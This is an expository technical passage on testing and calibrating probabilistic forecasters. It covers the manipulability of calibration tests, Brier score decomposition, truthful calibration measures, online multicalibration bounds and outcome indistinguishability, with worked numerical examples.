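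More data does not solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, let the tester collect outcomes forever and fail the forecaster at any point, without ever having to declare that she has passed. An ignorant forecaster can still almost match an expert's guaranteed chance of passing, as long as each verdict depends only on her predictions up to that point. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extends the result to all "Borel" tests that judge the whole infinite record of period-by-period forecasts, a class that includes the usual calibration tests. Shmaya's one exception relies on the axiom of choice.

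### Ways to catch an ignorant forecaster

A tester can do better by demanding a complete theory, in which the forecaster states in advance what she would predict after every possible history. The tester can also use predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after" before knowing whether it will rain tomorrow. A forecaster who only answers questions as they come never provides such a theory, though a tester with access to her program might work it out.

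Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, assign to each theory a set of sequences that has probability 1 under that theory but is "meagre", the topological kind of smallness that Belot used. The forecaster passes if the actual sequence is in the set. For the theory that events are independent and each has a 30% chance, the set could contain the sequences in which the event's frequency tends to 30%. Dekel and Feinberg show that, for some tests of this kind, each random strategy has uncountably many sequences on which the forecaster is certain to fail. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed an explicit test without that assumption.

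These tests are of little practical use. A tester who accepts a small risk of failing an expert can fail a forecaster in finite time, but can never pass her in finite time. The sequences on which she fails may also be very improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni note that, given any finite list of candidate probability laws, an ignorant forecaster can arrange to pass with near certainty under every law on the list.

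Pomatto rules out some possibilities by supposing that the true probabilities belong to a known family and that the forecaster must name a member of it. The tester imagines a Bayesian with a prior over the family, and passes the forecaster if the actual outcomes were more probable under the forecaster's predictions than under the Bayesian's. Pomatto proves that a reliable test that uses finitely many outcomes exists if and only if some such Bayesian's predictions are far enough from those of every member of the family.

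For example, suppose the tester knows that 100 events are independent and share one unknown chance, and the invented Bayesian uses Laplace's rule. A forecaster who says 30% passes if between 21 and 39 of the events happen, and if she is right, the probability of that is 96%. An ignorant forecaster passes for at most 21 of the 101 possible totals, whatever number she names. If the true chance were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, all 101 totals would be equally likely, so her average chance of passing would be at most 21%. Her chance of passing must therefore be 21% or less for some true chances, and this limit is lower for longer runs.

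Olszewski and Sandroni object that a tester who knows this much hardly needs an expert, since she could estimate the chance from the data herself. Testing becomes harder with weaker assumptions. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes a test that resists manipulation when the events are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. By Pomatto's criterion, no test for exchangeable laws can always reach a verdict in finite time, because an average of exchangeable laws is also exchangeable.

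**Limiting the forecaster's computing power.** Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on how much the ignorant forecaster can compute. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) uses this to design a test that treats the outcomes as the binary digits of a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. The forecaster fails only if the list is correct and she gave it a probability below, say, 5% after seeing the number. An expert rarely fails, because a correct list with a true probability below 5% rarely appears.

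An ignorant forecaster who wants to pass on every sequence must give the right factors at least a 5% probability for every number. Anyone could then factor a large number by drawing digits at random from her forecasts and checking the result, which would take about twenty tries on average. No fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers is known, and many cryptographic systems rely on the problem being hard. The test itself is fast, taking time proportional to the length of the record, but she can fail it only if the outcomes contain such puzzles. An adversary can easily produce them by multiplying primes it has chosen, but weather records presumably don't contain any.

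### Accuracy without a pass mark

Comparing forecasters is easier than certifying one. According to Foster and Vohra, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a tester can identify the expert within a fixed time by checking which of them assigned higher probability to the actual outcomes. If neither knows the true probabilities, both can still pass such comparisons with false forecasts.

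The Brier score also suits comparisons, and it separates into two parts. Let $p_t$ be the forecast, $a_t$ the outcome, and $\bar a(p)$ the fraction of times the event happened when the forecaster said $p$. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t(a_t-p_t)^2}_{\text{Brier score}}=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\bigl(p_t-\bar a(p_t)\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration score}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\bigl(a_t-\bar a(p_t)\bigr)^2}_{\text{refinement score}}.$$

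The calibration score here uses squares where the ordinary calibration error uses absolute values. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes among occasions with the same forecast. It is low if the forecaster separates the occasions when the event happens from those when it doesn't, even if she gives them the wrong probabilities. The first three rows of the table split the Brier scores given earlier for alternating wet and dry days into these two parts.

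| Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% before wet days, 0% before dry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% before wet days, 25% before dry | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 45% or 55% against the adversary above | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.2525 |

Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge experts by the Brier score. Refinement alone would be easy to fake, since a forecaster who never repeats a number gets a perfect refinement score of zero. But no fixed Brier score separates good forecasters from bad ones. The best possible forecaster of fair coin tosses scores 0.25, and a mediocre forecaster of easy events may get a much lower (better) score, so only scores on the same events are comparable.

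### Calibeating

A forecaster with real knowledge could guarantee calibration by switching to one of the randomised methods, but her forecasts would no longer use what she knows about the subject. Foster and Hart's alternative, "calibeating", removes the calibration score from her Brier score and keeps her refinement. Each time she is about to say 70%, she instead gives the percentage of the earlier times she was going to say 70% that the event happened. In the alternating weather, the forecaster who says 75% and 25% would say 100% and 0% from the third day on.

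This works for any forecasts and any outcomes, including those an adversary chooses. To see why, take one original forecast value that comes up $n$ times. Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th outcome on those occasions, $\bar x_{i-1}$ the frequency before it, and $v_n$ the variance of all $n$ outcomes. Then

$$n v_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac1i\right)(x_i-\bar x_{i-1})^2 .$$

For a forecast value used $n$ times, the corrected forecasts have a total squared error of $\sum_i(x_i-\bar x_{i-1})^2$. This exceeds $nv_n$, the value's contribution to the refinement score before averaging, by at most $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$. With ten forecast values, each used 100,000 times, the total excess is at most about 121 over a million forecasts, or 0.00012 per forecast.

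The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated. If the original forecaster always says 50%, the corrected forecast is just the frequency so far, and an adversary can reverse it as he reversed Laplace's rule. Foster and Hart therefore add a randomised version that is also calibrated, and they show how to calibeat several forecasters at once.

### When honesty costs calibration

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can sometimes lower her calibration error by misstating them, as Qiao and Valiant's cover-ups showed. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which events come in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin toss, the second never happens, and the third always does.

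| Coin toss | Outcomes | Honest forecasts | Strategic forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 1, 0, 1 | 50%, 0%, 100% | 50%, 50%, 100% |
| Event doesn't happen | 0, 0, 1 | 50%, 0%, 100% | 50%, 0%, 50% |

Over 1,000 blocks, the honest forecaster's calibration error averages about 12.6 from chance alone. The strategic forecaster balances each toss with a later event whose outcome is known, so her error is zero. But her Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

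A measure is truthful if stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. The Brier score is truthful, but it gives a forecaster an error of 0.25 for each toss of a fair coin even when she states the correct chance. A calibration measure should be "complete", meaning that correct forecasts of repeated coin tosses get an error close to zero per toss, and "sound", meaning that forecasts stating the wrong chance get a large error. Haghtalab and colleagues found that none of the existing calibration measures they examined was at once complete, sound and approximately truthful.

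Their own measure selects each round with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error on the selected rounds, and averages over all possible selections. In the example, the strategic forecaster can no longer be sure that a toss and the event she uses to balance it will both count. Over 1,000 blocks, she and the honest forecaster both get an expected error of about 8.9. In general, an honest forecaster's expected error is within a constant factor of the lowest that any strategy can achieve. But Qiao and Zhao found that even with random selection, U-calibration rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

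A calibration measure can be exactly truthful if the forecaster makes all her forecasts before learning any outcomes, as *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful when outcomes arrive one by one. Suppose a forecaster faces ten fair coin tosses, followed by ten events that are certain to happen. She honestly gives heads a 50% chance on each toss, and all ten land tails. Honest forecasts of 100% for the remaining events would leave her record miscalibrated, but if she keeps saying 50%, ten of her twenty 50% forecasts come true and her record is perfect. Any measure that ignores the order of the rounds and gives calibrated records better scores than miscalibrated ones will reward this dishonesty, and the paper extends the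 argument to measures that take order into account.

This opportunity arises only once in 1,024 games, so the average gain is tiny. Gokul and colleagues use this to build a measure that is almost exactly truthful. They count only the smooth calibration error that exceeds an allowance for chance, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The most a forecaster can gain by lying, as a proportion of her error, shrinks almost exponentially with the number of rounds.

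A truthful measure gives an expert a reason to be honest, but a good score on it doesn't mean the forecaster is an expert. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a forecaster who knows nothing can keep their measure to order $\sqrt T$ against an adaptive adversary, even without randomising.

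## Can forecasts stay calibrated on whatever questions the adversary picks?

A forecaster can stay calibrated on the questions an adversary picks if the adversary's rule for picking them belongs to a collection the forecaster fixed in advance. The collection can be very large, because the error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of its size. Over $T$ forecasts, the total error is of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, and in general no forecaster can do better. The guarantee does not cover rules outside the collection.

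### Calibrated overall, wrong for one user

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, states 80% confidence in every answer, and gets 800 right. Its overall calibration error is zero. One user asked 100 of those questions, all about drug interactions, and the model got only 30 of them right. Its forecasts implied 80, so the error on his questions is 50, or 0.5 per forecast. On the other 900 questions the model got 770 right, 50 more than its forecasts implied, which offsets the shortfall in the overall record.

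Other statistical guarantees have the same gap. In *Online Multivalid Learning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) consider methods that predict a range for each patient's outcome, with a guarantee that 95% of the ranges will contain the true value. Such a method can meet the guarantee even if its ranges are wrong for every patient in a group that makes up less than 5% of the total.

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018 and called it multicalibration. It requires calibration within every group of a collection $G$, where a group is a rule that picks out some of the occasions. Write $g(x,p)=1$ if group $g$ includes a question $x$ with forecast $p$, and 0 if it does not. The multicalibration error is the calibration error of the worst group,

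$$\mathrm{MCerr}(T)=\max_{g\in G}\;\sum_{p}\;\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t=p} g(x_t,p_t)\,(a_t-p_t)\Bigr| ,$$

where $a_t$ is the outcome. A group that includes every occasion gives back the ordinary calibration error. Weights between 0 and 1 are also possible, for occasions that belong to a group only partly.

If the collection contains "all questions" and "drug interactions", the model's multicalibration error is 50. It could reduce this to zero by stating 30% on the drug questions and 85.6% on the rest. Its Brier score would also improve, from 0.16 to 0.132, because its forecasts would reflect the difference between the two kinds of question.

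Dawid's theorem about coherent forecasters already covered any rule for selecting days that uses only what the forecaster knows beforehand. Later authors called these "checking rules". *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* traces the first online algorithms for them to Ehud Lehrer in 2001 and to Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra in 2003. Sandroni and his co-authors also allowed "forecast based" rules, such as "all days with a forecast above 70%".

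### A score for every group

Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025), in *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online $\ell_1$-Multicalibration*, give an algorithm for groups that depend only on the question. The forecaster uses the grid $0,\frac1m,\frac2m,\dots,1$. For each group she keeps a score between −1 and 1 at every grid value. A positive score means that events in the group have tended to happen more often than that forecast implies, and a negative score means less often. She also gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In each round:

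1. Read the question and find the groups that include it. At every grid value, add up their scores, each multiplied by the group's weight.
2. Find two neighbouring values with a positive total at the lower one and a zero or negative total at the upper one. Choose between them at random, with the odds from Foster's method: the chance of stating the lower value is the size of the upper total divided by the sum of both sizes. If the total at 0% is not positive, state 0%. If the total at 100% is not negative, state 100%.
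3. After the outcome, adjust the scores of the groups that include the question, at the values she might have stated. Raise them if the event happened and lower them if it did not, in proportion to the miss and to the chance of stating that value.
4. Increase the weight of groups whose old scores pointed in the same direction as the new misses, since their errors are growing. Decrease the weight of groups whose errors are shrinking.

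(The printed algorithm draws one group at random and uses only its scores. If two groups never overlap, it would often consult the wrong one, so the version here uses the weighted total, which makes the proof work.)

In an example round, the group "all questions" has weight 0.4 and the group "medicine" has weight 0.6. The event is that the model's answer is right.

| | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
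|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for all questions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Score for medicine | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total for a medical question | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Total for a tax question | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

For a medical question, the sign changes between 25% and 50%, so she states 25% with probability 1/6 and 50% with probability 5/6. For a tax question, she states 75% with probability 2/3 and 100% with probability 1/3.

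To see why this works, give each group points in every round, equal to its scores multiplied by the misses they apply to. If a group's scores were fixed at +1 wherever it ends with a surplus and −1 wherever it ends with a shortfall, its total points would equal its calibration error. Step 3 adjusts the scores by a standard method called gradient descent, which guarantees that the group's actual total falls short of this ideal total by at most order $\sqrt{mT}$. The reweighting in step 4 guarantees that the weighted average over all $N$ groups falls short of the highest group's total by at most order $\sqrt{T\log N}$. A large calibration error in any group would therefore make the weighted average large too, but the odds in step 2 limit that average to $\frac1m$ points per round, whatever the outcome, so no group can have a large error.

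This argument treats the forecasts as averages over the random draws. The luck of the draws adds an error of order $\sqrt{mT\log(TN)}$ in the worst group. With $m=T^{1/3}$, the total is of order

$$T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log(TN)} .$$

The number of groups matters so little because large deviations are rare. The chance that luck produces an error $k$ times the typical size falls roughly like $e^{-k^2/2}$, so the largest error among $N$ groups is only about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ times the typical size. Over a million forecasts, the bound that Ghuge and colleagues prove is about 0.2 per forecast for ten groups and 0.25 for a million groups. The collection of groups can even be infinite, if a finite number of them approximate all the others. Gupta and colleagues show that if there is a limit on how many groups a single question can belong to, their own algorithm's performance depends on that limit rather than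 on the total number of groups.

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm was the first efficient one whose error depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. It adds up exponentials of the errors, so that the largest error dominates the sum, and randomises between at most two forecasts to keep the sum from growing quickly. The error bound for each combination of a group and a narrow range of forecasts is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$, even if the forecaster rarely uses that range. Summing these bounds over all the ranges gives a total of order $T^{3/4}$, which is about three times $T^{2/3}$ at a million forecasts.

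### Small groups

These bounds limit a group's total error over the whole game, so they are weak for rare groups. In the opening example, the error on drug questions is 50, while $T^{2/3}$ for 1,000 forecasts is 100, so the guarantee doesn't rule that example out. If drug questions remained a tenth of the total and the forecasts stayed 50 points too high, their error would be $0.05T$, which exceeds $T^{2/3}$ only after 8,000 forecasts. With the constants in Ghuge and colleagues' proof, the error would exceed the bound only after tens of millions of forecasts.

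*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) gives each group an error bound that depends on how often the group comes up. The forecaster keeps two weighted accounts for each combination of a group and a range of forecasts, one for forecasts that are too high and one for those that are too low. In each round she solves a small game to find odds that keep the weighted total from growing. If a combination occurs $n$ times, its total error is at most of order $\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. A group with 1% of the questions therefore has a total error bound one tenth as large as the bound for all questions, but its bound per question is ten times larger. The method also covers groups that depend on the forecast, again with a total error of order $T^{2/3}$ apart from logarithmic factors.

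### Three groups that rule out a faster rate

In January 2026, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proved that no forecaster can improve on $T^{2/3}$, even with only three groups that never overlap. The adversary fixes everything in advance, and each question even tells the forecaster the true chance of the event. The chances run over and over through an evenly spaced grid between 25% and 75%, with steps of about $T^{-1/3}$, and the outcomes are independent. The groups compare her forecast with the true chance:

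- "too high" includes forecasts at least $\eta$ above the chance;
- "too low" includes forecasts at least $\eta$ below it;
- "about right" includes all the others.

The margin $\eta$ is a small multiple of $T^{-1/3}$, less than half a grid step.

With a million forecasts, the true chances could be 25%, 26% and so on up to 75%, with about 19,600 questions at each. If she always states the true chance, the number of events at each of the 51 values will still differ from the expected number by about 53 on average, through luck, for a total error of about 2,700. In ordinary calibration, she could reduce this to about 380 by always saying 50%. But her forecast would then be too high for every question with a chance below 50%, and the error for that "too high" group would be about 64,000.

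For the proof, suppose her forecast differs from the true chance by at least $\eta$ in at least a quarter of the rounds. The forecasts in "too high" are all too high by at least $\eta$, so on average these errors add up, and the same holds for "too low". One of the two groups must then have an expected error of at least $\eta T/8$, which is of order $T^{2/3}$.

If she strays less often, most of her forecasts are "about right", and the error comes from random variation in the outcomes. With $m$ chances on the grid, each comes up about $T/m$ times and leaves a surplus or shortfall of order $\sqrt{T/m}$. Since $\eta$ is less than half a grid step, no forecast can be about right for two different chances, so a surplus at one can't cancel a shortfall at another. The total is of order $\sqrt{mT}$, again $T^{2/3}$. Small adjustments within the margin can remove at most $\eta T$ of this, and $\eta$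 is set small enough that at least half remains.

She gains little by being honest only at convenient moments, for example by abandoning a value as soon as its surplus reaches zero, because she has to decide before she sees the outcome. However she chooses when to be honest, the variance of the luck she collects is the sum of the variances of the outcomes on which she was honest. If she is honest on half the questions that have a given chance, she still collects luck of order $\sqrt{T/m}$ on them.

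This proof shows that multicalibration is strictly harder than ordinary calibration, because a forecaster can keep the exponent of the ordinary calibration error to about 0.663, slightly below 2/3.

### Groups that ignore the forecast

When group membership depends only on the question, calibration error on a fixed number of groups need not grow faster than in ordinary calibration. Three overlapping groups, such as medicine, questions in Spanish and questions from new users, divide questions into at most eight cells according to which groups include them. The forecaster runs a separate copy of the best ordinary procedure in each cell. A group's error is then at most the sum of the errors in its cells. If each copy's error grows like the 2/3 power of the number of questions it handles, splitting the questions among eight cells at most doubles the total error.

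This method fails if the groups depend on the forecast, because she can't tell which copy to use until she has made the forecast. The error also grows with the number of groups. Ten groups can create 1,024 cells and increase the error about tenfold. Twenty can create over a million cells, so each copy might make only one forecast in a game of a million rounds.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* shows that about $(\log T)^3$ groups of this kind are enough to force an error of order $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The questions again reveal the true chances. The groups can't look at the forecasts, but together they still detect a forecaster who strays. A small version has four chances and four patterns of signs:

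| Pattern | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + |
| B | + | + | − | − |
| C | + | − | + | − |
| D | + | − | − | + |

Each pattern has a plus group and a minus group of questions. Suppose all four chances come up equally often and she always says 50%. Her misses cancel over all questions, but not in pattern B's plus group, where her forecasts are all too high.

Now suppose she always says 35%. She is too high only on the 30% questions, so the pattern that would capture all of her error is + − − −. It isn't in the table, but it equals (B + C + D − A)/2. The total distance between her forecasts and the true chances is therefore a combination of the errors on the four patterns, with weights whose absolute values add up to 2, so the error on at least one pattern must be at least half that distance in size.

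With $m$ chances, the weights needed for any dividing line add up to at most order $\log m$, and a sample of about $(\log T)^3$ patterns can approximate every line. She can therefore keep her multicalibration error low only if her forecasts stay close to the true chances on average. This requires her to spread her forecasts over many values, and random variation in the outcomes then leaves an error at each value. The proof shows that she can reduce this error by at most a logarithmic factor, even if she uses all past outcomes to choose each forecast.

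### Easier sequences

The forecaster's error may be much smaller when the adversary isn't trying his hardest. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* gives an algorithm that takes advantage of this without requiring advance information about the kind of sequence. The algorithm starts with the whole range from 0 to 1 as a single interval and forecasts the midpoint, 50%. After using an interval often enough, it splits the interval in half and uses the midpoints of the two halves.

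If the forecaster uses an interval of width $w$ $n$ times, rounding can add error of up to order $nw$, and luck adds error of order $\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Splitting the interval becomes worthwhile when rounding adds more error than luck, after about $1/w^2$ uses. In a game of a million rounds without groups, the algorithm splits the first interval after about 15 uses, an interval of width 1/2 after 59 and one of width 1/4 after 237. If the probability of the event stays the same, the forecaster keeps using only the intervals near that probability, so the grid becomes fine there and stays coarse elsewhere.

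Ignoring logarithmic factors, this gives an ordinary calibration error of order $\sqrt T$ if the chance never changes and $\sqrt{JT}$ if it stays constant within each of $J$ stretches. With a million forecasts and four stretches, the error is about 2,000, compared with 10,000 in the worst case. The advantage disappears at about $T^{1/3}$ stretches, or 100 in this example. Liu and colleagues, working at the same time, found an algorithm that also does well when the chance keeps changing but stays close to one value.

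With groups, a sequence can be easy even if the chance of a correct answer changes in every round. Suppose a model is right on 90% of tax questions and 50% of medical ones. A user who switches between the two subjects keeps changing the chance, but the subject of each question shows which chance applies. The forecaster can use that information if the collection of groups includes both subjects.

### Questions with many possible answers

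Multicalibration becomes much harder when a question has more than two possible outcomes. With $n$ outcomes, a forecast is a list of $n$ probabilities, and calibration requires the frequencies to match the whole list. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*, from October 2026, gives the worst-case rate as $T^{n/(n+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is $T^{2/3}$ for two outcomes, $T^{3/4}$ for three and $T^{10/11}$ for ten. The paper's example is forecasting the next token, or piece of a word, in a text. With tens of thousands of possible tokens, the exponent is so close to 1 that the guarantee is practically worthless.

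The paper's algorithm does better if the true probabilities vary in only a few ways. If in every round they are a blend of the same $k$ fixed lists of probabilities, in proportions the adversary chooses, the error is at most of order $n^{1/(k+1)}\,T^{k/(k+1)}$. The algorithm doesn't need to know $k$ or the lists. It builds its set of possible forecasts from averages of past outcomes, adding new ones only as those outcomes require. The table shows how many forecasts it takes to bring the bound down to 0.05 per forecast with ten possible outcomes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

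| True probabilities | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 4,000 |
| Blends of two fixed lists | 80,000 |
| Blends of three fixed lists | 1.6 million |
| Unrestricted | 2,000 trillion |

A matching lower bound, again with about $(\log T)^3$ groups, shows that these rates can't improve by more than logarithmic factors.

### Rules outside the collection

The forecaster can't protect herself by including every possible selection of questions. There are $2^T$ ways to select from $T$ rounds, and with $N = 2^T$ groups the bound $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log(TN)}$ is larger than $T$. No other method could succeed either. If she forecasts fair coin tosses, one selection contains exactly the tosses that land tails, and a forecast of 50% for heads is too high on all of them.

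She gets some protection against rules that nearly match a group in her collection. Ghuge and colleagues' proof implies that if a rule disagrees with one of her groups on 1% of all questions, its error per forecast is at most 0.01 higher than the group's. The protection also extends to rules she can build by adding and subtracting groups. If "medicine" and "drug interactions" are both in the collection, the error on medical questions that aren't about drug interactions is at most the sum of the errors on those two groups.

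She also doesn't have to know in advance which questions a group will contain. Noarov and colleagues' method only requires her to know, at the start of each round, how each group applies to that round. The collection could therefore include "questions that this user has asked before", which would help against the adversary who finds out which answers were wrong and asks only those questions again. A collection of subjects such as tax and medicine might not protect against him, because his repeated questions may be a small part of every subject.

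Adding a group increases the error only slightly, so a cautious forecaster would include every group she can think of. But these algorithms go through every group in each round, so their running time grows at least in proportion to the number of groups.

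## How much computation does it take to pass every efficient test?

A forecaster can pass every efficient test with moderately more computing power than the testers have if the testers see only cases, their outcomes and the forecasts for those cases. If the testers can also request forecasts for other cases, the forecaster can need vastly more computing power than they do. The proof of the second claim assumes that counting certain patterns in networks is hard, and the algorithmic breakthroughs of 2026 have not overturned that assumption.

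### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

A computer can pick out far more groups than any forecaster could list, so going through them one by one is hopeless. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, start from the tester's limits instead. Suppose a medical board audits a program that forecasts patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives a patient's file and an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened or a simulated one, drawn at random with the probability that the program forecast. A test, or distinguisher, is a procedure that reads this material and either accepts or rejects it. Its advantage is the difference between how often it accepts with real outcomes and how often it accepts with simulated ones. The program is outcome indistinguishable for a collection of tests if every test $A$ in it has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$:

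$$\bigl|\Pr[A \text{ accepts with real outcomes}]-\Pr[A \text{ accepts with simulated outcomes}]\bigr|\le\varepsilon .$$

A program passes such a test if the test accepts its simulated cases about as often as real ones. A program that forecasts certain survival for everyone would fail the test "accept if the patient survived", even though the test would accept every simulated case, because some real patients die.

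Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access:

1. **No access.** The board sees only the file and the outcome.
2. **Sample access.** It also sees the forecast for that patient.
3. **Oracle access.** It may also ask the program for forecasts on any other patients, real or invented.
4. **Code access.** It may read the program itself.

Here is a small example with two programs. Each row covers a quarter of the patients.

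| Patients | True chance of survival | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young non-smokers | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Young smokers | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Older non-smokers | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Older smokers | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the board has no access and its tests use only age. The test "accept if the patient is young and survived" accepts 35% of real cases. It accepts 25% when outcomes are simulated from program A, so A fails by ten percentage points. Program B passes because its forecasts average 70% for young patients and 30% for older ones, and both averages are correct.

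But B gets the effect of smoking backwards. With sample access, the board can use a test that accepts when the patient is young, the forecast is 90% and the patient survived. This test accepts 12.5% of real cases and 22.5% of simulated ones, so B fails too. The board would have caught B without seeing any forecasts if its tests had looked at smoking.

The first level corresponds to multiaccuracy, which requires the average forecast in each group to match the frequency of the event there. The second corresponds to multicalibration, which requires this match separately for each forecast value within the group. A group can be turned into a test that accepts if the case is in the group and the event happened. A test can be turned into two groups, the cases it would accept if the event happened and the cases it would accept if the event did not happen. Half of the patients are young, so Program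 A's error of 20 points on the young gives an advantage of ten points. For a group with 1% of the patients, an error of 50 points would give an advantage of half a point, so protecting small groups requires a very small $\varepsilon$.

### The user as a tester

An adversarial user with limited computing time is a tester of this kind. A user who reads a log of an assistant's answers has sample access. One who can put further questions to the assistant before judging an answer has oracle access, and one who has downloaded the model has code access. None of them can use a pattern in the assistant's errors that they can't compute. Logical induction, a theory of probabilities for mathematical claims, similarly covers only betting strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently.

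Oracle access is more powerful than sample access because the user can ask follow-up questions after he sees the case. Suppose instead that he can question the assistant for as long as he likes, but only before he sees the case, and can keep $t$ bits of notes. Dwork and colleagues show that a forecaster can then guard against him using only sample-access tests, by including one copy of his test for each of the $2^t$ possible sets of notes.

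Forecasts can pass all these tests and still be far from the true probabilities. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient procedure can tell them apart better than chance. A program that forecasts 50% for everyone is then off by 50 points on every patient, yet no efficient test at the first two levels can detect the error.

The definition also assumes a fixed population of cases. It covers a user who searches for errors, but not one who chooses the questions or outcomes as he goes. The online version described below covers both.

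### Building a forecaster by repeated correction

Dwork and colleagues construct a program that passes a given collection of tests as follows.

1. Start by forecasting 50% for everyone.
2. Look for a test with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the cases that the test accepts only if the event happens. If the test accepts real outcomes more often than simulated ones, raise the forecasts for these cases by half the advantage. If it accepts them less often, lower the forecasts by the same amount.
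4. Move the forecasts in the opposite direction for cases that the test accepts only if the event does not happen. Keep every forecast between 0% and 100%, and return to step 2.

This procedure starts with program A. The test for young survivors has an advantage of ten points, so the forecast for young patients rises from 50% to 55%. This correction reduces the advantage to 7.5 points, and each further correction reduces it by a quarter. With $\varepsilon$ set at two points, the advantage falls below $\varepsilon$ after six corrections, and the forecast for young patients is then about 66%. Six more corrections bring the forecast for older patients down to about 34%.

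The number of corrections has a limit because each one brings the forecasts closer to the true chances. Take the average squared distance between the two. It is at most 1/4 at the start, since no chance is more than 0.5 away from 50%. A correction based on an advantage of $\Delta$ lowers it by at least $\frac34\Delta^2$. There can therefore be at most

$$\frac{1/4}{\frac34\varepsilon^2}=\frac{1}{3\varepsilon^2}$$

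corrections, or 133 if $\varepsilon$ is five points. The limit doesn't depend on how many tests there are or how complicated the true chances are.

The finished program contains all the corrections, and its size depends on what the tests are allowed to do. Let $s$ be the number of elementary operations in the largest test, written as a circuit, and let $d$ be the length of a case file in bits.

| What the tests may use | Size of a program that passes |
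|---|---|
| Outcomes, with or without the forecast for the case | order $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Up to $q$ questions about other cases | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| The whole code, in polynomial time | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

In the first row, each correction adds two copies of a test and a little arithmetic, so after 133 corrections the program is at most about 400 times as large as a test. In the second row, each copy of the test also needs a copy of the current program to answer each of its questions. Even with one question per test, the bound on the program's size triples with every correction, so 133 corrections multiply it by about $10^{63}$. With code access, the growth is even worse if the tests can analyse the whole program, because larger programs allow larger tests, which add larger corrections. But if the extra work the tests do on the code grows no faster than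 about the square root of its length, a program of order $s/\varepsilon^4$ suffices.

### Why follow-up questions are expensive

These sizes are for one construction, and a cleverer one might need less. But Dwork and colleagues show that, if counting cliques is hard, every construction for oracle access requires a lot of computation. A $k$-clique in a network is a set of $k$ people who all know each other. Checking every set of $k$ people in a network of $n$ takes about $n^k$ steps.

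A tester can count $k$-cliques much faster if someone else will count $(k-1)$-cliques for him. For each person in the network, he asks how many $(k-1)$-cliques there are among that person's acquaintances. He adds up the answers and divides by $k$, because the sum counts each $k$-clique once for every member. For example, to count the 4-cliques among five people who all know each other, he asks how many triangles each person's four acquaintances form. The answer is four for each person, so the total is 20, and dividing by four gives five 4-cliques.

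The proof uses a population of networks at different levels. Each network has a yes-or-no outcome, a single bit computed from the number of triangles at the first level, the number of 4-cliques at the second, and so on. Each level has one test, which computes the correct outcome and accepts if the outcome it receives matches. The first test does this computation by itself, and every other test does it using the forecaster's answers about smaller cliques.

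Real outcomes always match, but simulated outcomes match reliably only if the forecasts are close to 100% when the event happens and close to 0% when it doesn't. The forecaster must therefore get nearly all the triangle counts right to pass the first test. The second test can then use her answers about triangles, so she must get the 4-cliques right too, and the same reasoning applies to each larger size up to the largest cliques. If she answers wrongly about a few networks, the tester can recover the correct count from her answers about other, randomly chosen networks.

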